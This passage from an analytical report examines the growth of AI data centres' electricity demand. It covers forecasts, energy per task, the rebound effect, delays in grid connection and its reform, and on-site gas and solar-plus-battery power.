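The forecast assumes that its three parts are independent, but they may not be. A developer that can't make its runs longer may settle for less computation instead of building a larger data centre. The cost of hardware also roughly doubles each year, as the power does, and at that rate it would rise a thousandfold in ten years. EPRI thinks that fourfold growth in computation will end "almost certainly by the 2030s".

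### Forecasts for all data centres

The largest training run uses only a small part of the power that AI needs, so forecasters estimate total demand in other ways. *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) relies on the IEA, EPRI and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Mytton judges sources strictly. In an earlier review of 258 estimates of data centres' energy use, he found only two reliable sources.

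In April 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected that the world's data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. By November the agency's figure was roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The later figure comes from a scenario based on governments' stated policies, so the small increase may not mean the agency has changed its view.

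*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the Berkeley laboratory's latest study, projects data centre demand of 649 TWh for the United States alone. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026), a study for EPRI, projects that data centres will use 9% to 17% of the country's electricity in 2030, up from 4% or 5% today. Mytton gives that range as 383 to 793 TWh.

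| Forecast for 2030 | Area | Electricity | Average power | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2026 | World | 950 TWh | 108 GW | Counts servers shipped and allows for bottlenecks |
| IEA, November 2026 (Euronews) | World | about 1,000 TWh | 114 GW | Scenario of governments' stated policies |
| Smith and colleagues | United States | 649 TWh (521 to 843) | 74 GW (59 to 96) | Counts servers and AI chips shipped |
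| Wilson and colleagues | United States | 383 to 793 TWh | 44 to 91 GW | Adds up operating, unfinished and announced sites |

All four cover every kind of data centre, not only those for AI. The IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused sites to triple between 2025 and 2030, to about 465 TWh, or half of the data-centre total.

Smith and colleagues build their estimate from the equipment:

1. They use sales records and forecasts to estimate how many servers and AI chips operators buy each year.
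2. They assume a lifespan, five years for AI servers, to work out how many are running.
3. They multiply each type by its average power, which depends on how hard it works and what it draws when idle.
4. They add storage and networking, then multiply by PUE.

The third step affects the estimate of total consumption most. In the main estimate, inference servers run at about 20% of capacity, and idle AI servers draw 20% of their rated power. If both figures were 30% for inference, total consumption would be 21% higher. If shipments of AI chips were 15% lower, it would be 11% lower. If AI servers lasted only four years, it would be 9% lower, because fewer would be running at any time.

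Custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, made up 27% of shipments in 2024. Smith and colleagues have no data on how many go abroad, so they assume all of them are used in the United States, which probably makes the estimate too high.

The IEA also counts servers, but its 2025 report gives a much lower figure for the United States, 426 TWh. Replacing that with the Berkeley figure of 649 TWh would raise the IEA's world total from 950 to about 1,170 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments. Part of it may also come from how the forecasts treat shortages. The IEA allows for slow grid connections and scarce equipment, including memory, and says that these bottlenecks make faster growth less likely in the near term. Smith and colleagues' chip forecasts already reflect limited production, but they don't model a shortage of grid power. Their figure is therefore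 roughly what American data centres would use if they could power every chip they could buy.

Wilson and colleagues base their estimate on building sites and developers' plans. Their range is wide partly because nobody knows how many announced sites will open. Mytton considers their estimate more reliable as a guide to where developers want the grid to grow than as a forecast of consumption.

Data centres also need larger grid connections than their average power use suggests, because sites keep spare capacity for backup and maintenance. Smith and colleagues assume that a site uses half of its connection on average, so their 74 GW of average demand would require 148 GW of connections. Figures for the same data centres may therefore differ by a factor of two, depending on whether they are for average demand or connection capacity.

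### Energy per task

According to the IEA, the energy used for an AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. Yet data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, and AI-focused ones used 50% more. Both can be true because:

electricity used = number of tasks × energy per task

If AI-focused sites had only ever done one kind of task, a tenfold fall in energy per task and a 50% rise in electricity would mean 15 times as many tasks. The main AI companies reported about three times as many active users over the past year. The average user must therefore have asked for more, or for harder things. (This is only a rough guide, since the same sites also train models.)

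Better chips account for little of the tenfold fall, contributing a factor of about 1.4 a year. EPRI reports that better training methods let developers reach a given level of performance with about a third as much computation each year. Together, the two make a factor of about 4. The rest comes from measures such as using smaller models and serving many users at once. The calculation for training runs leaves out better training methods because developers have used them to make better models rather than to make their runs smaller.

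The IEA estimates that a simple text reply from a large model uses about 0.3 watt-hours. An agent, a program that works through several steps on its own, can use about 50 watt-hours on a task if the model also reasons at length, which is more than 150 times as much. Both figures count only the electricity used by the processors. Agents can also keep working when nobody is waiting for an answer.

Simple text replies cannot account for the forecasts of AI's electricity demand. If AI answered every internet search worldwide, it would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Kauf (2026) points out in *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the IEA, that today's data centres have enough electricity to produce more text in a year than all the world's adults could read.

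The IEA expects data centres to use 465 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. That is enough for 25 billion agent tasks a day at 50 watt-hours each, or about three for every person on Earth. If the energy per task keeps falling, it would cover far more. So the forecasts depend on people and companies using AI for work that takes much more energy than chat, such as agents and video, or on developers continuing to make their training runs larger. Kauf also says the projected growth depends on new uses. AI companies haven't published how they expect to divide their future capacity among these uses, which makes the forecasts hard to check.

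### The rebound effect

When a service becomes more efficient, it usually becomes cheaper and people use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. It reduces the energy saved, and if use grows enough, total consumption rises. This extreme case is called the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

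Suppose a task becomes k times as cheap and needs 1/k of the energy, and use grows by a factor of kᵉ, where e measures how strongly people respond to the lower price. Then:

change in total energy = k^(e − 1)

If the price and energy use of a task both fall to a tenth, and the price elasticity of demand (e) is 0.8, people do about six times as many tasks and total energy use falls by 37%. If e is 1.2, they do about 16 times as many and total energy use rises by 58%. The IEA's figures for 2025 show energy use per task falling tenfold and total use rising 50%, which would fit an e of just under 1.2. The true elasticity is probably lower, because models also became more capable, and people would have used them more even at the old price.

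A saving in electricity alone would hardly change the price of AI. Electricity is about 7% of a data centre's cost, so halving the electricity bill would lower the total by about 3.5%. A large rebound, in which lower prices lead people to use more AI, requires chips and software to make computing as a whole cheaper, which they have done.

The rebound can be much stronger where the supply of power limits how many chips a company can run, because the company can use the electricity it saves to run idle chips, leaving its total consumption unchanged. Microsoft's quick sale of freed capacity is a similar case.

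More efficient models have not yet led companies to spend less on AI. Early in 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek drew attention for training models with about a tenth of the computation that similar American ones had needed. According to EPRI, every large American cloud company then announced a substantial increase in AI investment. They may have planned those increases anyway, so this is weak evidence that efficiency increases demand, but it counts against the idea that efficient models would soon reduce it.

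### False alarms and how recent forecasts have fared

Earlier predictions of soaring demand from computers were badly wrong. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, recalls that in 1999 the US coal industry claimed information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. Senior officials believed it, and companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants. In 2023 data centres used 4.4% of American electricity. Lovins, a physicist and longtime advocate of energy efficiency, thinks investors may be repeating the mistake with AI, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

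Digital services grew much faster than their electricity use in the 2010s, mainly because of gains in efficiency. Companies moved computing from their own server rooms to large cloud data centres, which kept machines busier and cooled them more efficiently. The industry's average PUE, the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to the amount used by its computing equipment, fell from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022. That drop alone cuts the electricity needed for the same computing by about 30%.

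Mytton argues that AI can't repeat this gain because its developers already use the most efficient sites. Google reports an average PUE of 1.1, so removing all its remaining overhead would save only 9%. Mytton is still sceptical of the highest forecasts because companies have a strong financial reason to find other savings.

Lovins has a stronger case against forecasts based on developers' requests to utilities. A developer may approach several utilities about one project, so adding up requests can count the same data centre more than once. By February 2025, large users in Texas had asked for 99 GW, more than the state's record demand of 85.5 GW. Less than a year later, the requests exceeded 230 GW.

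The forecasts of the past few years have done much better than the one from 1999, and several were too low. EPRI's highest scenario in 2024 had data centres using 9.1% of American electricity in 2030. In the 2026 study, 9% is the lowest. A 2023 forecast of 14 to 19 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2028 was out of date by the end of 2025, when Epoch AI estimated 30 GW. In *Scaling Intelligence*, Epoch AI had itself assumed only about 10 GW for 2025 and growth of 60% to 70% a year, which would have reached 30 GW in 2027. (Some of that difference may come from a change in how it counts.)

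Forecasts of electricity use have been more accurate. The 17% rise in 2025 matched the IEA's projection. The Berkeley laboratory's 2024 report gave a range of 325 to 580 TWh for the United States in 2028, and Smith and colleagues now expect 464 TWh, near the middle. But they lowered the laboratory's estimates for 2023 and 2024, mainly because fewer AI chips had shipped than they first thought.

Lovins expected data centres to account for 5% to 10% of the growth in the world's electricity use up to 2030. In 2025 they accounted for about 70 TWh of the 849 TWh of growth, or 8%, which is within that range. He thought they could plausibly account for a quarter of growth in the United States. That looks low, since the IEA expects almost half and Smith and colleagues' figures imply a third.

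Even that third depends on a forecast that all other American demand will grow by 24% between 2024 and 2030, after many years with hardly any growth. If it grows by only half as much, data centres will account for half of the total increase. In that case, a utility that builds for the full forecast could end up with too many power plants even if data centres grow as expected.

### How efficient chips can become

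Chips can't keep getting more efficient forever. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found that the computation a computer could do with a given amount of energy doubled about every 1.6 years between 1950 and 2000. Since then it has doubled about every 2.6 years, a gain of 30% a year. AI chips have improved somewhat faster, but the IEA says their gains are gradually slowing as transistors become harder to shrink.

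A conventional chip uses energy whenever a transistor switches or a signal travels along a wire. Engineers can reduce the energy each uses, but only down to a limit. According to EPRI, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that these chips could become between 50 and 1,000 times as efficient, with a median of 200. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would become 50 times as efficient in about 12 years, 200 times in 16 and 1,000 times in 21. The limit is therefore unlikely to matter before the mid-2030s, though progress could slow well before chips reach it.

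Data centres can also save energy outside the processor. Networking, cooling and other equipment in the servers use about as much power as the AI chips themselves, so eliminating that use completely would save half the total. Training runs typically achieve only 30% to 40% of their chips' theoretical speed, which leaves room for an improvement of at most about 2.5 times. Manufacturers are also working on stacking memory on top of processors and sending data between chips as light, both of which reduce the energy spent moving data. Better software isn't subject to the limit on chips, since it reduces the number of operations a task requires.

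None of these gains could sustain the present growth in training for long. If computation grew fourfold a year for ten years from 2025, the largest training run would need about a million times as much. Suppose that by then chips were already 200 times as efficient and a run lasted 15 months instead of 100 days. The power needed would still rise from 80 MW to about 90 GW, three times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. If chip efficiency kept improving at the current 40% a year, it would be only 29 times as high, and the run would need around 640 GW, almost half of all the generating capacity in the United States. Developers will have to slow the growth in computation long before chips reach their physical limit.

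## How long it takes to connect a data centre to the grid

Developers expect a data centre project to take one or two years, but Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that she expects 50% to 60% of projects to take longer. Works in Progress blames the connection process, arguing that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but has difficulty delivering it to them.

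This is true of energy but doubtful for power. Utilities build plants and lines for the few hours of highest demand, so they have plenty of spare capacity most of the time but little or none at the peak. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024. The same essay reports that ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, expects to fall short of demand in the summer of 2028, and that PJM could not buy enough future capacity in 2025 to cover its forecast demand. A data centre that wants firm power therefore depends on new power plants as well as new lines, and those plants also have to wait to be connected.

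### From application to switch-on

A power plant's request to join an American grid goes through five stages:

1. **Application.** The developer files a request, pays a deposit and shows that it controls the land.
2. **System study.** The grid operator adds the project to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and looks for lines and transformers that would overload.
3. **Upgrade estimate.** The operator works out what it would cost to prevent the overloads, and the developer decides whether to go on. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point. A further study then prices the physical connection.
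4. **Agreement.** The two sides sign a contract that fixes the operating terms and who pays for what.
5. **Construction.** The utility builds the upgrades while the developer builds the plant.

Data centres go through a separate but similar process, with rules that vary more from place to place. ERCOT keeps a queue of large users. PJM has no such queue and relies on local utilities to report the large customers they expect, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). The best statistics on waiting times are therefore for power plants. CSIS's 2025 estimate of up to seven years in Northern Virginia is for data centres, but it is the upper end for one crowded area.

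*Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), from the Berkeley laboratory, collects records from grids with about 97% of American generating capacity. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), from Interconnection.fyi, the data company that works with the laboratory, continues the series to June 2026. Many records lack dates, so the medians are approximate.

| Year the plant opened | Median wait from request to operation | Source |
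|---|---|---|
| 2005 | under 20 months | Works in Progress |
| 2008 | 22 months | Rand and colleagues |
| 2015 | 36 months | Rand and colleagues |
| 2024 | 55 months | Rand and colleagues |
| 2025 | 66 months | Interconnection.fyi |
| 2026, first half | 58 months | Interconnection.fyi |

Faster studies could remove only part of this wait. For plants that opened in 2024, the median time from signing the agreement to starting operation was 35 months, up from 19 months in 2015. In California, the typical solar farm built since 2018 took more than four years from signing to operation. Rand and colleagues attribute this largely to factors outside the connection process, such as finding a buyer for the electricity, getting permits and waiting for transmission lines.

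### Why queues fill with projects that nobody builds

Most grid operators have traditionally taken requests in order of arrival and charged little for a place in the queue. A developer often can't find out what a connection will cost without applying, so it makes sense to apply early and in several places. If a company files five requests for one planned data centre, it will withdraw four even if it builds what it planned. The extra requests lengthen the wait, which gives other developers a reason to apply before they have customers.

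By the end of 2024, developers had withdrawn 72% of the grid connection requests they made between 2000 and 2019, and only 13% of the capacity they asked for was running. The laboratory's July 2026 edition, which the American Public Power Association summarises, adds requests made in 2020, and the share of capacity running at the end of 2025 was still 13%. Projects also fail for lack of permits, finance or buyers, so speculation doesn't explain all of this.

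A withdrawal can disrupt other projects because each study assumes that the earlier ones will go ahead. Suppose a line has room for another 500 megawatts and three projects apply in turn:

- Project A asks for 400 megawatts, which fit.
- Project B asks for 300, which don't, so the operator assigns it a $60 million upgrade that adds 600 megawatts of room.
- Project C asks for 400, which fit exactly in the space left by B's upgrade, so C pays nothing.

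If A withdraws, B fits on the existing line and no longer needs the upgrade. But without the upgrade, only 200 megawatts remain for C, which now faces an unexpected bill. The operator has to study B and C again, and if the new bill makes C withdraw, any project behind C may need another study. Works in Progress describes an extreme case in which a restudy raised a 242-megawatt wind farm's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million when the farm was already running.

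Requests to connect to the Texas grid far exceed what it could serve. At the end of 2024, large users had asked ERCOT for 63 GW, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. ERCOT (2026) put the total at more than 438 GW in June 2026, nearly 90% of it for data centres. By August it had reached an estimated 474 GW, according to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026). That is about five and a half times the grid's record peak demand, and far more than the previous section's forecasts for all US data centres in 2030.

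### Equipment

Even a project with a signed agreement needs equipment and often a new transmission line. Works in Progress cites a survey in which power developers named transmission construction as the top cause of delay. Kauf's timeline of bottlenecks runs to six years and includes gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines, as well as memory and advanced packaging. Kauf attributes the 2025 surge in turbine orders to both data centres and general growth in electricity demand.

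The gap between the capacity developers request and the capacity they build is widest for gas. Gas capacity in American connection queues grew from 247 GW to 305 GW in the first half of 2026, by Interconnection.fyi's count, but the EIA reported that developers planned to open only 6.3 GW that year. Developers have historically completed about 17% of the gas capacity they requested. If that share holds, they would build 52 GW of the 305 GW, which would take about eight years at the 2026 pace.

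Manufacturers can increase turbine output, but not quickly. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, one of the three main makers of large turbines, said in 2025 that it would double its output within two years. A developer that orders one of the extra turbines still has to install it and build the rest of the power plant.

### Studying projects in groups

The cluster study is the remedy with the longest record. The operator models many projects together and divides the cost of shared upgrades among them. If ten equal projects share a $200 million upgrade, each pays $20 million. If one leaves, the others pay about $22 million each, which most can probably absorb. If five leave, the rest pay $40 million each, and more may leave as a result. Cluster studies therefore work best when weak projects leave early.

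In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, told the grid operators under its authority to adopt cluster studies. It also required higher deposits and firmer proof that developers control their land. Results since then have matched the reform's aims. Developers who withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 40 months in 2024, and several grid operators signed agreements for record capacity in 2025.

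The shorter wait for completed plants is weaker evidence of the reform's effect. A plant that opened in early 2026 after a 58-month wait applied in 2021, before the reform, so the new rules can have affected only the later part of its wait. The queue's decline from nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 to 1,919 GW in June 2026 is also hard to interpret, because 43 GW of it came from PJM removing old requests whose owners had not reapplied. The queue of SPP, a grid operator in the central United States, grew from 131 GW to 172 GW between 2023 and 2026 despite similar reforms, according to S&P Global (2026).

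Cluster studies are also slow. In PJM's first cluster, the three rounds of system studies took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, or 15 months in all, according to PJM's *Interconnection Study Statistics* (2026). The number of projects fell from 306 in the first round to 130 in the third. Those that withdrew had spent an average of 536 days in the process, so PJM was still losing many projects late.

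ERCOT wants to do the same for large users. It found that each big request could invalidate the studies of projects further along, and in June 2026 Texas regulators approved a plan to study such requests in batches. Under the original schedule, applicants in the first batch would learn in spring 2027 how much power they could have. They would then have to put up money and prove they controlled a site, and ERCOT would publish its plan for new lines that autumn.

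On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data centre connections until the state had audited the queue, and ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, delayed the first batch. BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could hold up 49.8 GW of data centre load and cost projects as much as $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

### Connecting before the upgrades

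Unlike other states, Texas lets a new power plant connect without waiting for upgrades to the wider network. Under this "connect and manage" approach, the grid operator, ERCOT, tells the plant to cut output when the lines are full. Since 2010, connection requests in Texas have taken an average of 23 months to reach an agreement. Developers there completed 22% of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2019, the highest share of any region.

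Other grids also offer connections without guaranteed access when lines are congested, but Rand and colleagues found that these requests took 35 months, compared with 36 months for a firm connection, and the difference was not statistically significant. The option alone evidently doesn't save time if the project still goes through a slow process. Outside Texas, developers requested firm connections for 84% of the capacity in the queue, partly because many grids pay plants to be available at the peak, and a plant without a firm connection loses those payments. Texas makes no such payments, so developers there give up less by going without a firm connection.

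The comparison suggests that waiting for upgrades accounts for a good part of the delay. Connect and manage might not be as fast elsewhere, because Texas also has different regulators and a different mix of projects. A data centre could likewise connect before upgrades are finished by agreeing to cut its use at peak demand.

### Auctioning places

Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in small clusters of projects that the grid operator would study quickly. Developers know things that a scoring system can't easily capture, such as whether neighbours will object, and a high bid would show their confidence that the project will go ahead. MISO, PJM and SPP already have fast tracks, but officials choose the projects by set criteria.

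An auction would probably remove many speculative requests, because a place in the queue would no longer be nearly free. However, the essay's main evidence is the success of tradable fishing quotas, and a grid differs from a fishery in that a less profitable project, whose developer would bid less, may benefit the grid more. An auction also would not add turbines or lines unless the operator spent the proceeds on them.

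### Federal action on large users

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or change their rules for large users. The orders cover new customers of 50 megawatts or more, according to *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, by the lawyers Wilson and Li (2026). The orders call for studies within 60 to 90 days, deposits that rise as a project advances, and temporary service while a utility builds grid upgrades. Wilson and Li expect shorter queues in the long term but little immediate effect.

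Part of the difficulty is legal, because states have long regulated data centres as retail customers, while FERC regulates transmission. In October FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to curtail large users that didn't bring matching new generation. The commission found that the plan intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

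The grid operators submitted new proposals on November 16 (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM proposes to study power plants and large users together and cut the process from two years to one (PJM Inside Lines, 2026, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*). It has asked for a decision within 120 days, so even if approval is prompt, the first results would probably not arrive before 2028.

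*The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026), written for an association of corporate electricity buyers, argues that the combined queue would slow down both power plants and customers. The risk is real, because a data centre that withdrew could disrupt the results for power plants in the same study. PJM acknowledges that neither generation nor transmission is being added fast enough, and that its planners can influence only the speed of the studies.

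FERC has also approved a plan by MISO, whose grid runs from Louisiana to Minnesota, to speed up older interconnection studies. Without the plan, groups of projects totalling about 125 GW would have faced further delay, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*.

### A delay or a ceiling

A delay and a ceiling have different effects on growth. If every data centre opens D years late and the capacity that companies want grows at a rate g, then:

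capacity in use = capacity wanted ÷ (1 + g)ᴰ

At 50% growth and a two-year delay, companies always have 44% of what they want, but their capacity still grows by 50% a year. They can reduce the harm by applying earlier. A ceiling is worse because it limits how many gigawatts the grid can connect each year. The wait then depends on the backlog of serious projects:

wait in years = backlog ÷ gigawatts connected per year

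Suppose companies apply to connect 15 GW of serious projects a year to a grid that can connect 10 GW a year. After four years the backlog is 20 GW and a new project waits two years. After eight years the backlog is 40 GW and the wait is four years. Applying earlier doesn't help the industry as a whole, because the grid still connects only 10 GW a year. In the early years the 10 GW limit would look just like a delay. It would show up later as a wait that keeps growing while the amount connected each year stays flat.

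Waits to connect American power plants to the grid grew for almost two decades, but they fell in early 2026, and connection agreements are at a record high. Together with Microsoft's steady growth in capacity, this suggests that grid connections are causing long delays nationally rather than capping growth, though turbine supply could still limit how much capacity is added each year for the rest of the decade.

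Grid constraints can keep new data centres out of a region while existing ones expand. In 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told grid operators to weigh data centre requests against local constraints, and EirGrid, the national operator, then all but stopped offering new connections around Dublin. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 21% in 2023, mainly because existing sites used more of their contracted capacity. The Dublin grid was effectively closed to newcomers for four years, until the regulator allowed connections again in December 2025 for new sites that provide generation or storage to match their demand.

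A better test of whether connections hold AI back would compare the power that new chips need with the power that new sites receive:

extra idle chips (GW) = chips delivered − chips retired − new power switched on

If American companies received chips that needed 12 GW in a year, retired old chips that used 1 GW and switched on 8 GW of new supply, chips needing 3 GW would be left in storage. The supply figure would have to include on-site power plants, and the chip figure would have to exclude chips sent abroad. Several years of these figures would show whether grids are catching up.

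By June 2026 ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had approved large users to start drawing 8.9 GW, but their individual peaks that month added up to only 4 GW (ERCOT, 2026). More than half of the approved capacity was therefore unused for reasons other than a lack of approval from ERCOT. Some of it may belong to sites that are filling up on schedule, and the total includes cryptocurrency miners and factories as well as data centres.

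## Ways to power a data centre without waiting for the grid

A company facing a long wait for the grid can build its own power plant, or it can change when and where it uses electricity so that the existing grid has room for it. On-site gas plants have delivered the most power so far. By October 2026, American data centres had 4.9 GW of on-site gas capacity running and another 15.8 GW under construction, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), which cites the research firm Cleanview. The industry calls on-site power "behind-the-meter" because it doesn't pass through the utility's meter.

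### Gas turbines, engines and fuel cells

Utilities usually build gas plants with one or two very large turbines. These use fuel efficiently, but they are scarce, and a plant takes about two years to build once the turbines arrive. Data centre developers therefore tend to buy smaller machines of four main kinds. An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine that spins a generator instead of pushing an aircraft. An industrial turbine works the same way but is designed for use on the ground, so it is simpler and cheaper to service. A reciprocating engine has pistons, like a car engine. A fuel cell makes electricity from gas by a chemical reaction, without burning it, so it emits almost no pollution other than carbon dioxide.

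Pandey and colleagues give these costs and waiting times as of December 2025:

| Machine | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Lead time | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | weeks |
| Reciprocating engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | up to 10 months for the larger ones |
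| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | not given | weeks |

Prices and waiting times are rising for all of these options, and an air-pollution permit can add a year or more, even in Texas. Pandey and colleagues observe that the supplier who can deliver first tends to win the order, almost regardless of the machine's other qualities. The developer Williams is installing 30 turbines and engines of four models at one of Meta's sites in Ohio. A single model would be easier to maintain, so Williams evidently put speed first.

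### xAI's power plant in Memphis

The best-known on-site plant belongs to xAI, which in 2024 needed power for a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis, Tennessee. Instead of waiting for new turbines, it rented 16-megawatt turbines small enough to travel by truck and added 34 truck-mounted gas engines from another supplier. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought 140 megawatts of data centre capacity online in 122 days. By the end of 2025, the company had more than 500 megawatts of turbines near its data centres.

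This plant was meant as "bridge power", which a data centre uses until its grid connection is ready. The turbines can then stay as backup, instead of the diesel generators a data centre would normally buy. xAI also saved money by using the site for training. A training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, and developers must plan for restarts anyway because large clusters of chips often break down. xAI could therefore do without many of the spare generators that a site serving customers would need.

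Other companies can't copy everything xAI did. The supply of rental turbines is limited, and xAI ran some of its turbines without permits, which led to legal battles that were still going on in November 2026. When Tennessee could not approve more generation in time, xAI built a larger plant just across the state line in Mississippi. The 122 days are therefore close to the fastest possible, and a company that orders new machines and waits for its permits can expect to take two or three years.

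### The cost of reliability

The American grid delivers power 99.93% of the time, which leaves about six hours of outages a year. It can do this because thousands of power plants back one another up. A data centre that relies on its own plant has to buy the backup itself. Suppliers usually recommend at least one spare unit in case of a breakdown, and often a second so that maintenance can go ahead:

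capacity to build = (units needed + spare units) × size of one unit

A 200-megawatt data centre needs seven 30-megawatt turbines. Two spares bring the total to 270 megawatts, 35% more than it uses. If it relied on a single 200-megawatt turbine, two spares of the same size would bring the total to 600 megawatts. Small turbines are therefore often cheaper for a plant without a grid connection, even though large ones burn less fuel per kilowatt-hour.

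The IEA estimates that on-site gas plants need 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre's demand. The Meta site is near the middle of that range, with 306 megawatts of capacity for 200 megawatts of demand. Part of the extra capacity is for sudden swings in power use. Thousands of chips in a training run start and stop calculating together, so server load can repeatedly change by more than half of its maximum within a second. Generators can't adjust their output that fast, so operators add batteries, or heavy flywheels that release energy as they slow down.

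Even with 50% more capacity than the data centre draws, the power plant is a small part of the total cost. The 1 GW site in Epoch AI's cost model draws 1.14 GW at full load, so it would need about 1.7 GW of turbines. At $1,850 per kilowatt, the turbines would cost $3.2 billion, compared with the roughly $45 billion per gigawatt that Anthropic's lenders are financing.

The price of the electricity depends mostly on how long the plant runs. Suppose fuel costs 4 cents per kWh, investors want an 8% return, and the data centre uses 71% of its maximum power on average. If the owner spreads the cost of the turbines over 20 years, the turbines add 4.5 cents per kWh, for a total of 8.5 cents before maintenance. That is close to the 8.34 cents that American industry pays for grid power. If the grid connection arrives after five years and the turbines then have no value, they add 11 cents, for a total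 of about 15 cents. That would raise the yearly cost of the whole data centre by only 6%. Renting generators costs more than 30 cents per kWh, according to North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, but companies rent them for a short time.

### How much on-site gas will open

Developers have announced far more gas plants than they have started to build. Cleanview lists over 115 GW of announced plants for American data centres, but only 18% of that capacity was running or under construction in October. In April, the IEA's satellite tracking showed that about a fifth of projects had begun clearing land or building. Estimates of the total vary. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts the American pipeline at 47 GW, while BloombergNEF has counted 165 GW, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data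 Centers* (2026), which stresses that this is not a forecast.

Construction has sped up, however. Michael Thomas, who runs Cleanview, writes in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026) that operating capacity nearly doubled between June and October and capacity under construction roughly quadrupled. He adds that Anthropic went from an insignificant buyer of such power to one of the largest. A near doubling to 4.9 GW means around 2.4 GW opened in four months, or about 7 GW a year if that pace continued.

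The 20.7 GW of capacity now running or under construction could reliably serve 12 to 16 GW of data centres, after allowing for the IEA's 30% to 70% overbuild. Projects that start in 2027 could still open by 2030, so the IEA's forecast of 15 to 27 GW looks reasonable. SemiAnalysis's suggestion of more than 40 GW by 2028 looks too high, because in little more than two years developers would need about twice the capacity they have so far built or begun.

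On-site plants also compete with utilities for equipment. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos) reports that the gas-fired capacity under development in the United States has risen by 50% to 378 GW. But small turbines and engines are less scarce than the large turbines utilities prefer, so on-site plants probably add some supply.

On-site gas plants also emit more carbon dioxide than the grid does for the same amount of electricity, because few will use the efficient combined-cycle design and about 40% of American grid power comes from nuclear plants and renewables. Newsroom America cites a BloombergNEF estimate that all the planned plants together would emit 345 million tonnes a year by 2035, which is 152 million more than if the data centres used the grid. Most of these plants may never open, so the real figure should be much lower.

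### Solar panels with batteries

Solar panels need no turbines or fuel, but supplying a data centre that draws a constant 1 GW, or 24 GWh a day, takes 4 GW of panels at a capacity factor of 25%. The panels can run the data centre directly for 8 to 10 hours a day. Batteries have to cover the other 14 to 16 hours, which takes 14 to 16 GWh of storage.

A real project needs somewhat more panels and batteries, because batteries lose some of the energy they store and winter days are short. The Al Dhafra complex, under development in the United Arab Emirates, will use 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries to supply a constant 1 GW. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *24/7 renewables*, estimate that its power will cost $70 per MWh, based on a construction cost of $5.94 billion and a discount rate of 5%. Repaying the construction cost over 20 years accounts for about $54 of that. At a 10% discount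 rate, the repayment alone would be $80 per MWh, excluding running costs.

Cloudy weather is a harder problem than night. If clouds cut the output of 4 GW of panels to a quarter of its usual level, the site falls 18 GWh short each day. Covering three such days in a row would take 54 GWh of stored energy. At $140 per kilowatt-hour, the batteries would cost $7.6 billion, and most of their capacity would sit unused for nearly the whole year. A gigawatt of gas turbines could cover the same days for less than $2 billion.

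Dardour and colleagues calculated what it would cost to turn the yearly output of a 100-megawatt solar farm in Las Vegas, one of the best American locations for solar, into a constant supply. The cost rises with reliability, which they define as the share of that supply the system delivers. Without batteries, the power costs $43 per MWh. Batteries alone can raise reliability to 80% while keeping the cost below $80 per MWh, but beyond about 86% the cost climbs so steeply that the researchers call it the "battery wall". Extra panels help because they produce more on dull days. With another 62 megawatts of panels and 592 megawatt-hours of batteries, the farm would reach 95% reliability for $113 per MWh.

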